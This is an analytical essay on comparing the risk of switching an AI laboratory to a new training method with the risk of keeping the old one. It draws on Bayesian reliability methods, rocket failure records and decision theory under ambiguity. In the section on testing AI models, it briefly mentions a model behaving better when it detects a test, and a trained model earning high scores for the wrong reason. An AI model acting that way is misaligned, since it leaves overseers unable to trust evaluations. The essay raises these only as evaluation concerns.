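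In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results arrive. Few people can defend such a detailed prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the worst result.

The assessor's central belief is that the new system is "not worse than the existing system", meaning that its probability of failure is no higher. Her confidence, c, is the probability she gives to this belief being true. Medical-device and railway rules rely on informal versions of the same idea.

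Suppose first that A's failure probability on a random request is known exactly, and call it pA. With probability c, B is no worse than A, so in the worst case it fails with probability pA. With probability 1 − c, B is worse than A, and since the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, it may fail every time. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore:

c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − pA)

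If pA is 0.001 and c is 0.9, this comes to 0.1009. B looks about a hundred times worse than A, although the assessor is 90% sure it is at least as good. Nearly all of the 0.1009 comes from the remaining 10%, in which she assumes B always fails.

In practice the assessor won't know A's failure probability exactly. Suppose she is only 99% sure that it is 0.001 or lower. In the worst case, the 1% in which A is bad falls within the 90% in which B is no worse than A, where "no worse" is little comfort. That leaves 89% in which B is both no worse than A and at or below 0.001. Testing then changes the result quickly:

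| Clean tests of B | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |

The first few tests have such a large effect because a single success rules out a B that always fails. After ten clean tests, the worst remaining possibility is a B that fails on nearly one request in ten, since it would still pass all ten tests 37% of the time. The assessor initially put the probability that B is bad at 11%, and the tests lower it to 4.4%. B's overall chance of failing on a request is then about 0.005, which is 4.4% of that failure rate plus 95.6% of 0.001, the failure rate if B is good.

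This is encouraging for anyone proposing a replacement, but without the assessor's prior beliefs, the ten clean tests do not show that B is nearly as good as A. They show only, at 95% confidence, that B's probability of failure per test is below 26%. Most of her confidence in B comes from what she already believed about A and about how B compares with it. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily and knew of no case in which anyone had assigned a value to c.

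There is also a limit to how far clean tests of B can lower the worst case. Even after 10,000 of them, it stays at about 0.001, because B may be exactly as good as A and A may be exactly at its limit. Better knowledge of A can help the case for replacing it, because the worst case can fall below 0.001 if the assessor has grounds to think that A might be much better than that. For example, if she gives a 50% chance that A has no faults at all and keeps her other beliefs, 1,000 clean tests of B bring the worst case down to 0.00036.

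The sponsors still need to justify the value they give c. Littlewood and colleagues think confidence can be high, but not complete, when the new system is the old one with extra checks added, because the checks may introduce a fault. If the change is a repair, an assessor could cautiously set c at 0.5, since experience suggests that repairs succeed more often than they make things worse. Replacing a part with a more reliable one supports confidence less than it appears to, because the new part may follow its specification more closely than the old one and still make the system worse if the specification is wrong. For instance, B's second model might apply the written rules more consistently than human raters do, but this would help only if the rules describe good answers.

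### Why the old system makes an optimistic starting point

A reviewer who is certain that B is no worse than A might use her opinion of A as her prior distribution for B, then update it with B's test results. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives an optimistic answer, even though it seems cautious to assume that B is only as good as A.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose she thinks A is equally likely to fail on 1% of requests or on 0.01%, and she initially thinks the same of B. B then passes 1,000 tests. A system that fails 1% of the time would almost never pass them all, so she concludes that B almost certainly fails on 0.01% of requests.

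But B could be better than A without being very good. If A fails on 1% of requests, B might fail on 0.1%, and it would then have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The reviewer can no longer dismiss the bad case, and B's expected failure probability after the tests is 0.036%, more than three times her answer. She had assumed that a bad B would fail as often as a bad A, and therefore that the tests would easily detect it.

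The gap can persist even after much testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a full prior distribution for A and is certain that B is no worse than A. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is 2.6 in 100,000, while the shortcut gives less than 1 in 100,000.

### What happens after a failure

Those results assume that B passes every test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem for a single system, which may have failed during testing. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and says how likely each range is. The solution then gives the lowest probability that the system will handle its next m requests.

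An assessor might want a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 requests correctly. If she uses a uniform prior, a common choice that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests are enough. If she commits herself only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, the worst case can require 46,861 clean tests.

| Failures during testing | Total tests, uniform prior | Total tests, worst case |
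|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The totals include the failed tests, and the worst-case figures depend on the ranges the assessor chooses. With some ranges, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure, because her stated beliefs still allow for a very unreliable system.

Laboratories often start a new count of successes and failures after they repair a fault. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the old count and assume that the repair changed nothing. Reviewers should ask B's sponsors whether B's clean record began after a repair, and ask the same about A. If A's incidents led to repairs and the count restarted after each one, A may look better than it is.

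Salako and Muhammad's results still assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens when an assessor doubts this. They find that if she starts with too little confidence in the system, more clean tests can eventually lower that confidence. This is because a long clean run could also come from an unreliable system whose failures occur in clusters that the tests haven't reached yet.

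### Do tests of AI models meet these conditions?

Protection systems in British nuclear power stations are well suited to such tests. Bishop and Povyakalo describe how engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station, to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Engineers can list the events that trigger such a system, like a failed pump or a loss of coolant, and estimate how often each will happen. The system normally resets after each demand, and engineers can easily tell whether it worked because it should shut the reactor down.

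An AI laboratory has a harder job. It can get a reasonable sample of what people ask now by drawing test requests at random from the logs of its existing models. But customers ask for different things when a model can do more, and attackers look for the requests on which it fails. Nobody can predict how often attackers will find them, so a clean result on ordinary requests is little evidence of how the model will handle deliberate misuse.

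The laboratory can make its tests closer to independent by starting each one in a fresh conversation and varying the requests. Three hundred rewordings of one request are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests. The steps in a long task depend on one another, so it is safer to count the whole task as one trial. Long tasks are slow and expensive to test, so the clean record for them will usually be short.

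AI models also seldom pass every test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to continue testing after failures. Testers draw inputs at random, keep a running upper bound on the chance of a failure they haven't seen before, and stop when the bound falls below a limit set in advance. This helps a laboratory decide how long to look for new failures, but the laboratory must still judge the known ones separately. The bound also applies only to inputs like those drawn.

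For rare harms, even a good sample may be too small. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 100,000 prompts shifts the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur therefore recommends other kinds of evidence for such harms rather than ever larger prompt sets. However, nobody knows which harms are that rare in a particular model.

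A clean result also depends on a person or another model recognising harmful answers. If that judge misses half of them, 300 clean results support only the claim that fewer than 2% of answers are harmful. The problem is worse if the model behaves better when it detects a test, because the laboratory could then run a million tests without learning how the model behaves with customers. This affects A's record in real use less than B's test results, but A's record is only as reliable as the laboratory's ability to notice A's failures.

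## When is novelty itself a reason for caution?

Suppose the reviewers have graded the evidence for every part of A and B and estimated a probability for each failure on their two lists. One of them still wants to mark B down because it is new. She is worried about failures that are on neither list, and she thinks B has more of them.

She argues that new things fail in ways nobody has listed, and that people discover and remove these failures through use. She concludes that a system used for years has fewer of them left than a new one.

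### Do new things fail in unlisted ways?

Rockets are a good test of the first step. Engineers often estimate a rocket's reliability by probabilistic risk assessment, listing the ways it can fail and combining the probabilities, much as the reviewers did for A and B. Using a database of all launches from 1980 to 2017, Cross and Vesely (2018) report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets failed significantly more often on early flights than these assessments had predicted. They explain that the assessments typically describe a mature rocket, from which testing and repairs after real flights have removed many of the early causes of failure.

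The lists may also cover the wrong things. Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed databases of past launch failures and found that the main root causes were faulty human interactions rather than unreliable components. A list of B's ten parts would miss such a cause if it left out, say, the possibility that an employee loads last month's rules into the second model.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) observes that an engineer designing a product typically questions some parts at a time and takes the others for granted. This keeps the uncertainty manageable, but a failure can come from a part nobody was questioning. He adds that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk of a complex technology. If the reviewers put B's risk at 6.5%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that their whole analysis is badly mistaken, that chance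 could matter more than the 6.5% estimate.

The rocket record supports the first step, but the overall failure rate doesn't show why rockets failed more often than predicted. The predictions may have left out some kinds of failure or underestimated the probability of those they listed. In either case, the reviewer is right to expect a new method to do worse than its list of possible failures suggests.

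### Does use remove them?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, before car air bags came into mass use around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many body types, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor. Engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and less severe. Because testing before release can miss problems, many jurisdictions require makers of drugs and some medical devices to keep looking for unexpected ones after sales begin.

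For this to work, somebody had to notice the injuries and trace them to the air bag. Hansson shows how easily that can fail with an example of three hypothetical chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, so they can detect an increase but can't tell which cases the chemical caused. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which is indistinguishable from random variation. By his rule of thumb, studies can reliably detect only an increase of about a tenth or more over the normal rate, so a chemical that kills one person in 100 through a common disease can go unnoticed.

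Use therefore removes conspicuous failures but may leave subtler ones in place. The laboratory would have heard within a day if A made models insult customers, but years of use might not reveal a slight tendency to agree too readily with a customer's mistaken diagnosis.

Survivorship is also a problem for the second step. Suppose there are 20 new types of rocket, of which ten fail on half their flights and ten fail on a tenth. About six of the 20 first flights will fail, or 30%. If companies abandon every type that fails, five of the bad types and nine of the good ones will fly again, and about 24% of second flights and 19% of third flights will fail. The failure rate has dropped by about a third, although nobody has improved any of the rockets.

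A customer who picks a surviving rocket still benefits, because the survivors are better on average. But this selection removes only rockets whose failures make a company give up. A training method with harms that nobody notices stays in use as easily as a good one.

### Does the old system have fewer left?

Even if use has removed many of A's failures, the third step fails if the conditions of use have changed, as they had for Ariane 5's alignment software. The change can be as ordinary as a cold day. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports that how often hot gas got past the seals in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters varied with the air temperature, and that this pattern was already present in the flights before the loss of Challenger.

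Risk can also increase with age. According to the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular that the Federal Register (2025) announced, the failure rate of reused rocket hardware has historically followed a bathtub curve, which starts high, falls to a flat stretch, and rises again as parts wear out. A training method doesn't wear out, but the longer a laboratory uses it, the more time attackers have to learn its weaknesses.

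The third step also assumes that B starts with at least as many unlisted failures as A did. That may be false if B removes a hazard altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways to make a process that uses inflammable materials safer. Engineers can isolate the sources of ignition and install fire extinguishers, but an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. If they switch to materials that don't burn, they also prevent fires from causes nobody has thought of, starting on the first day. Similarly, if A requires raters to read customers' private conversations and B doesn't, B removes every way a rater could leak them.

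The argument is strongest when A has run for years under steady conditions, staff have noticed and repaired its failures, and B removes no major hazard. A reviewer may then reasonably count novelty against B even after the listed tests, but she still has to say by how much.

### What the first flights of new rockets show

One way to quantify novelty is with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. Launch regulators need one because they must estimate the danger to people on the ground before a new rocket has flown. Under the US rule that the FAA's draft explains, if a rocket or stage has fewer than two flights, its operator must account for all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. Once it has flown twice, the estimate must account for all the vehicle's own flights in a statistically valid way.

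The FAA's 2005 guide covers the first and second launches of new rockets worldwide from 1980 to 2002. It counts a developer as experienced if one of its earlier rockets had a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less. A newer example in the FAA's draft circular covers the first two flights of new rockets by new operators, in three groups based on whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was also new.

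| First two flights of new rockets | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2002, operators with no earlier success | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| 1980–2002, experienced developers | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| New operators in the newer example, all groups | 19 of 67 | 28% |
| New operators, highest-risk group | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| New operators, middle group | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| New operators, lowest-risk group | 5 of 26 | 19% |

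The rockets in the first two rows were all new, yet their failure rates differ by a factor of more than two. Much of the apparent risk of a new rocket may therefore come from its builder's inexperience. But the samples are small. The "middle" group failed slightly less often than the "lowest-risk" one, and the FAA found too much overlap between those two groups to treat them as separate categories.

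A base rate also depends on which launches people count and how they define failure. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* puts the loss rate for new rockets on their maiden flights at 50% since 1990, but 30% since 2000. The Space Review calls "new vehicle" and "failure" the hardest terms to define, and notes that few vehicles are truly new. If an operator builds a rocket from stages and a guidance system that have flown before, but never together, the FAA gives their earlier record less weight or none. The FAA defines failure in terms of public safety, so it counts a successful mission that drops debris outside the planned area as a failure, but not a launch whose satellite reaches orbit and doesn't work.

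### Replacing the base rate with evidence

If reviewers express the risk of novelty as a number, they can revise it as evidence comes in. In 2000, however, the FAA proposed assigning a new rocket a failure probability of 31% for its first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15, and using the rocket's own record only after that. Under this proposal, a rocket with 14 successful flights and no failures would still have been assigned a 31% chance of failure on its 15th.

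In its 2005 guide, the FAA called that method rigid and offered another. For the first two flights, an operator estimates the probability of failure from the record of similar rockets, using the upper end of a 60% confidence interval to be cautious. Five failures in 18 launches give an estimate of about 40%, and eight in 11 give about 86%. After two flights, the rocket's own record replaces this estimate. The FAA gives a reference value for each possible record, and also accepts a Bayesian estimate that adds two imaginary flights, one of them a failure, to the real ones.

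| The rocket's own record | FAA reference value | Estimate with two imaginary flights |
|---|---|---|
| Two flights, no failures | 28% | 25% |
| Two flights, one failure | 50% | 50% |
| Eight flights, no failures | 9% | 10% |
| Eight flights, two failures | 28% | 30% |

The last row is evidence against preferring the old rocket just because it is old. After two failures in eight flights, its estimated chance of failure is 28%, the same as the raw failure rate of experienced developers' new rockets.

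In its newer draft, the FAA keeps the base rate for longer, because two or three flights provide little evidence. It prefers that operators combine the record of similar rockets with the rocket's own, and drop the record of similar rockets only after a long enough history shows that the rocket is different. But under the same draft, an operator that predicted an 8% failure rate should re-examine the method behind the prediction if the last two failures were fewer than about eight flights apart.

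Ground tests can also lower a rocket's estimated chance of failure before its first flight. Cross and Vesely calculated how often each kind of part had failed on the first two flights of past rockets. From these rates, they estimated a 13.4% chance that an imaginary two-stage rocket would fail on its first flight. The estimate fell to 9.0% when they credited three kinds of part with five flights' worth of experience, to reflect heritage hardware or extensive testing. The five flights were an assumption that a real operator would have to justify.

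A laboratory could do something similar with its own history. Suppose its new training methods have spoiled 20% of their first runs, while A has spoiled 12% of its first runs on each new model. B's novelty then adds 8 percentage points of risk, not 20, because the next model will be new whichever method trains it. The reviewers shouldn't add the 6.5% from their list of B's parts, since the 20% already includes listed failures. If they treat the 20% as worth five runs, one of them spoiled, ten clean runs of B lower the estimate to one in 15, or 6.7%. The weight of five runs is a judgement, but colleagues can argue about it, which is harder to do when a reviewer says only that B is new and repeats the objection after ten clean runs.

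The penalty also matters less while few people depend on the new system. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses new aircraft types, which might make only 1,000 test flights before approval but may go on to make 100 million flights or more. Regulators can't get evidence for all of those flights in advance. They can instead ask for enough confidence in the first six months, when the fleet is small, and then use the failure-free flights from that period to support the next six months with a larger fleet.

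### Do unknown dangers cancel out?

Some proposals are too unlike anything earlier to have a base rate. A sceptic may argue that reviewers should then ignore unknown dangers because they cancel out. The new method might have a catastrophic effect that nobody has imagined, but so might the existing one, and nobody has any reason to think either is more likely.

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), an article on nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts some arguments that move from the mere possibility of an outcome to a conclusion about what to do, and rejects others. People can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action could set off a conflict that ends in war, but so could any failure to act, so he would leave that possibility out of most decisions. He contrasts this with the case of a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol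 and puts it to his head for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but the visitor should still listen to a bystander who tells him not to pull the trigger.

Hansson proposes two tests to separate such cases. The first, the test of alternative causes, is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the proposal. The complaint that nanotechnology will divide rich from poor does poorly on this test, because any useful new technology could do the same. The second, the test of alternative effects, is whether an opposite outcome is at least as plausible and as important. Someone might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ, in case they prove toxic after years of use. But the devices might also cure diseases better than present treatments, and ignoring that possibility would bias the decision against the research.

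The worry that "B might teach the model something terrible that we haven't thought of" is not a reason to prefer A if A is about to train an equally unfamiliar model. The worry is stronger if B removes the people who would have noticed something odd, because that danger is specific to B. Dismissing the worry does not give reviewers a reason to choose B.

Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, had already set out criteria for when unknown consequences deserve serious weight:

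- **Asymmetry of uncertainty.** One option must involve more of it than the other. Raising pensions might lead to nuclear war by some unknown route, but so might not raising them. Releasing a new species of earthworm that displaces the common one brings much more uncertainty than leaving the soil alone. Asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient.
- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested phenomena. Physicists sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator would create a form of matter that swallowed the earth. They set the fear aside because particles from space with the same or higher energies hit the earth all the time, so the collisions weren't new.
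- **Limits in space and time.** If people know that the effects will stay in one place or end soon, the unknown part matters less. Chemically stable pesticides have no such limits.
- **Interference with complex systems in balance.** After a major disturbance, it may be impossible to restore an ecosystem or the atmosphere.

On these criteria, B deserves little extra caution while it is used on one small model in a closed research environment, and more if the laboratory plans to use it for every model it releases. The asymmetry between A and B is also smaller than the one between the new and old earthworms, because the soil already existed and more or less worked, while A's next model doesn't exist yet.

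The criteria don't specify how much weight an unknown danger should get, and Hansson doesn't expect exact criteria. Formal rules for choosing under unknown probabilities don't settle the weight either, because they require a list of possible outcomes. Giving an unknown danger too much weight can also block useful research. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might convert all the water on earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater didn't exist, which they might never have learned if everyone had obeyed the warning.

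### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which has many versions, is the best-known attempt to turn such worries into a rule. *Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener, 2003) contrasts a weak version with a strong one. In the weak version, from a declaration that ministers adopted in Bergen in 1990, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the strong version, from the Wingspread Statement of 1998, whoever proposes an activity must first show that public health and the environment will be safe.

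The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, since both carry risks. Wiener similarly argues that no activity could meet a "no harm" standard, including medicine, manufacturing and precautionary regulation, which may reduce one risk and create another. A laboratory that used only methods proven harmless would have to reject B and also stop using A. It might not even be able to justify a pause, if that left customers with older and less safe models for longer.

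Defenders can fall back on the weak version, which forbids nothing and only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Wiener finds it unobjectionable but not very helpful, because there is always uncertainty and the principle gives no guidance on what to do about it. The weak version can also count in favour of a new method, because if there are signs that A is causing serious harm, lack of full proof is no reason to delay replacing it.

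They can also defend the strong version as a rule about who must supply the evidence. The Wingspread Statement places that burden on the party that will benefit and is most likely to have the information. This is a good reason to ask B's sponsors for tests, and it also applies to A. The laboratory benefits from A and holds the logs of its failures, so it is the obvious party to show that A is safe.

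Another reply is to apply the principle only where the unknown dangers are clearly greater on one side, as with the earthworm. The principle then no longer rules out every option, which avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes. But reviewers have to establish that asymmetry first, and in doing so they will have largely settled the question using Hansson's criteria.

### Irreversibility

The Bergen declaration mentions irreversible damage, which is a separate issue from novelty, though people often confuse the two. Felling an ancient forest is irreversible but not new, and a laboratory can try a new training method and delete the model the next day.

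Being able to go back is valuable because people can act on what they learn. Suppose B is equally likely to cause two fewer harmful incidents a month than A or two more. If the laboratory has to commit to B for a year, the expected difference is zero. If staff can tell after one month which case they are in, and can return to A without any loss, the bad case adds two incidents and the good case avoids 24. On average, B then avoids 11 incidents over the year. The calculation fails if a month isn't long enough to tell, or if one of the two extra incidents is a catastrophe, because returning to A doesn't undo the harm B has done.

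Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can't be undone because the laboratory can't recall the copies. This counts equally against A or B if the laboratory plans to publish the weights of models trained with that method. Rejecting B can also be hard to undo, because the researchers who understand it may leave and the laboratory may build so many tools around A that switching later becomes too expensive.

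Postponing the choice keeps both options open only in some circumstances. For example, people can keep nuclear waste in temporary storage while they look for a better method, or bury it so that they can retrieve it later. Waiting is a poor choice if the problem gets worse in the meantime, or if nobody is likely to look for the better method. A reversible choice is also a poor one if it is much worse than the best permanent one. A laboratory that puts off B "until there is more evidence" should therefore be able to say who is collecting that evidence and how many models it will train with A in the meantime.

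## How can the risk of switching and the risk of staying be compared?

To compare switching to the new method, B, with keeping the existing one, A, for another year, the reviewers have to measure both risks in the same unit. In an example with invented numbers, they count an incident, such as a released model helping someone commit a serious crime, as a loss of 100 units. A has a 4% chance of causing an incident in any year. The reviewers think B is probably sound, which would make its yearly chance 1%, but they see a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would make its yearly chance 15%. Switching costs 0.5 units for new software and staff time.

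Staying with A for a year has an expected loss of 4% of 100, or 4.0. B's overall chance of an incident is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15%, or 3.8%, so the expected loss from switching is 3.8 plus 0.5 for the switch itself, or 4.3. Staying is therefore better over one year. Over three years, the expected loss is 12.0 for staying and 11.9 for switching, because the 0.5 is counted only once. B's expected loss from incidents is 0.2 lower each year, so it takes two and a half years to offset the 0.5. These figures assume that the laboratory would keep B for the whole period even if it were flawed.

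The one-year result depends entirely on the 0.5 added for switching. If the 0.5 is only money and the reviewers' job is to judge safety, they should leave it out, and B then has the lower total after one year, 3.8 against 4.0. If part of the 0.5 is risk, because staff will make mistakes while they learn the new software, that part belongs in the safety comparison.

### How sure do the reviewers need to be about B?

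The 20% is the number the reviewers know least about, so it helps to ask how high it could be before switching stopped paying. Call the chance of a flaw q. Over one year, the expected cost of switching is:

0.5 + 1 × (1 − q) + 15 × q = 1.5 + 14q

This is less than 4.0 if q is below 2.5/14, or about 18%. This break-even probability rises to about 20% over three years. It can't go above 21.4% however long the laboratory keeps B, because at that probability B's yearly risk equals A's.

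In this example, higher stakes slightly favour B over the familiar method. If an incident cost 1,000 units and switching still cost 0.5, the one-year break-even probability would be 21%, because the cost of switching would be smaller relative to the cost of an incident.

With a break-even probability, the reviewers don't have to agree on q. If one puts it at 3% and another at 10%, both should favor switching. If their estimates run from 15% to 25%, they can't use the calculation to decide, since nobody can estimate the chance of a hidden flaw in a barely tested method that precisely. They would do better to gather more evidence about B than to keep debating the estimate.

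### What a staged trial is worth

The laboratory could get that evidence from a staged trial, using B in a limited way, with a stopping rule, before switching fully. Suppose the trial adds a loss of 0.3 units and always detects the flaw if there is one. In the 80% of cases in which B is sound, the laboratory switches and loses 1.5 units over the following year. In the other 20%, it stays with A and loses 4.0. The expected loss, including the trial, is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 2.3 units, compared with 4.0 for staying with A and 4.3 for switching to B untested. A trial this accurate would be worth running as long as it added a loss of no more than 2.0 units.

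Real trials make mistakes. Suppose this one catches only 80% of flaws and wrongly fails 10% of sound methods.

| B's true state | Trial result | Chance | Method used afterwards | Cost over the year | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 72% | B | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Sound | Fail | 8% | A | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| Flawed | Pass | 4% | B | 15.5 | 0.62 |
| Flawed | Fail | 16% | A | 4.0 | 0.64 |

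The last column adds up to 2.66, and including the trial brings the total to 2.96. If B passes the trial, the chance that it is flawed falls from 20% to about 5%, well below the break-even probability. If it fails, the chance rises to only 67%, so one in three methods that fail would have been sound. The laboratory should consider this before abandoning B permanently.

The calculation assumes that the trial causes no incident. If it might cause one, the trial is still better than staying with A as long as the chance is below about 1%, because the trial lowers the expected loss by 1.04 units and an incident counts as a loss of 100. The calculation also leaves out the time the trial takes. If the trial fills the first three months of the year, while the laboratory keeps training its models with A, the expected loss over the year rises to 3.39. Most of the increase comes from using A for longer.

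A bigger worry is that the trial may be unable to reveal rare failures. A flawed B would have an 85% chance of getting through a year of normal use without an incident, so a year without one would lower the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17.7%. To make the trial useful, staff therefore need to look for something that happens more often than incidents and points to the same flaw, such as the second model misreading a rule or the trained model finding an answer that earns a high score for the wrong reason.

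If the flaw leaves no such signs, the trial does more harm than good. Suppose it catches no flaws and still wrongly fails 10% of sound methods. A laboratory that followed its results would have an expected loss of 4.8, more than if it had stayed with A and run no trial. With these numbers, a trial has to catch at least 35% of flaws to be worth running. Staff can estimate the catch rate by planting known flaws in copies of B and counting how many their colleagues find, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

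### When A's risk is uncertain too

The example so far assumes that the reviewers are unsure about B but certain about A. The 4% estimate for A would have to come from its track record, which covers short answers much better than long programming tasks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A's yearly risk is 3%, and a 10% chance that it is 13% because raters are missing harmful steps in long tasks. The average is still 4%, so the expected loss from staying is still 4.0.

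The change matters, however, to a reviewer who goes by the worst case. Before, she compared 15% for B with 4% for A and easily rejected B. Now she compares 15% with 13%, so she still prefers A, but only just. If A's bad case had been 16%, she would have chosen B. Part of A's earlier advantage came from comparing B's worst case with A's average.

The uncertainty about A's risk also makes A worth investigating. Suppose an audit could establish whether that risk is 3% or 13%, and that no trial of B is possible. At 3%, the laboratory would stay with A, for an expected loss of 3.0. At 13%, it would switch to B, reducing its expected loss from 13.0 to 4.3. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average expected loss is 3.13, so the audit is worth up to 0.87 units. A perfect trial of B is worth more, at 2.0 units, but the audit may take much less work because the laboratory already has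 A's logs. After a perfect trial of B, the audit would not change this decision, since the laboratory would switch to a sound B and reject a flawed one whatever it learned about A.

### Ambiguity

The reviewers might object that the 20% and the 10% are guesses. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can represent by numerical probabilities, and uncertainty, which they can't.

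Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown proportion. Drawing a ball of the winning colour earns $100. Most people preferred to draw from the first urn when the winning colour was red, and also when it was black. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who avoids the second urn when red wins seems to think that fewer than half of its balls are red. But then she should also think that more than half are black, and choose that urn when black wins.

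Ellsberg put such questions to other theorists at seminars and gave them time to reconsider. Some, including Leonard Savage, who had written the standard axioms of rational choice, kept to their choices even after seeing that they had broken those axioms. This was a small group of academics answering hypothetical questions, but later laboratory experiments found that the same pattern was common. According to Ellsberg, many people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates.

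The decision theorist Howard Raiffa defended the axioms by adding a coin toss to the choices. In the two-urn case, the player tosses a coin to decide which colour wins. The unknown urn then gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever it contains, the same as the other urn, so her reason for avoiding it seems to disappear. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the original choice. His reply is stronger for the laboratory than for the urns, because a coin toss cannot make a flawed B sound.

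If ambiguity does deserve weight, reviewers need a rule for it. The best known is the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in which the decision-maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one. She calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. With costs instead of utilities, she chooses the option whose highest expected cost is lowest.

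Suppose the reviewers consider it plausible that B has a 10% to 30% chance of a flaw and that A has a 5% to 30% chance of being in its bad state. Over one year, the expected loss is then 2.9 to 5.7 for B, including the loss from switching, and 3.5 to 6.0 for A. Under the maxmin rule, the reviewers would choose B because its highest expected loss is lower. If they instead considered every probability from 0 to 100% plausible, the highest expected loss would be 15.5 for B and 13.0 for A, so they would choose A.

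The result therefore depends on which probabilities the reviewers admit, and the theory doesn't determine which ones they should. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she had such a set, but the set can differ from person to person. Under one axiom, which expresses dislike of ambiguity, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The mixture can work as a hedge, like the coin toss over the unknown urn. None of the axioms refers to an existing option, so reviewers who accept them have a reason to avoid ambiguity in any option, including A if it is ambiguous.

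Many people will find the maxmin rule too pessimistic, since it ignores everything except the worst distribution. Ellsberg proposed averaging the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the best estimate the more the decision-maker trusts it. With the narrower ranges, A has a best estimate of 4.0 and a worst case of 6.0, while B has 4.3 and 5.7. The two averages are equal when the best estimate gets half the weight. Reviewers who trust their best estimates more than that would stay with A, and those who trust them less would switch to B, which has the better worst case.

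### A rule that starts from the existing option

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002; first circulated in 1986) proposes a rule that does treat the existing option differently. Its decision-maker also has a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. Often neither option passes this test, so she can't rank them. Bewley adds an "inertia assumption" that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers the alternative.

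The laboratory would switch to B only if B cost less than A for every admissible pair of probabilities. Because the two ranges are independent, B's highest cost would have to be below A's lowest. B's highest cost is 5.7 and A's lowest is 3.5, so the laboratory stays with A. Now suppose that the laboratory had adopted B last year and someone proposes going back to A. B's cost no longer includes the switch, so it ranges from 2.4 to 5.2. Even if going back is free, A's highest cost is 6.0, which is above B's lowest cost of 2.4, so the laboratory stays with B.

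| Rule | Figure for A | Figure for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at the best estimates | 4.0 | 4.3 | A |
| Maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, narrower ranges | 6.0 (worst) | 5.7 (worst) | B |
| Bewley's rule, with A in use | 3.5 (best) | 5.7 (worst) | A |
| Bewley's rule, with B in use | 6.0 (worst) | 2.4 (best) | B |

The last two rows have the same evidence and differ only in which method is in use. Bewley's rule therefore assumes a preference for the existing system rather than justifying it. He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and says it would be equally rational to choose an option that can't be ranked against the initial position. He also says that Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict his theory, because the theory doesn't predict which urn people will choose. Reviewers can't cite a dislike of the unknown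 urn as a reason to keep A, since neither urn was already in use.

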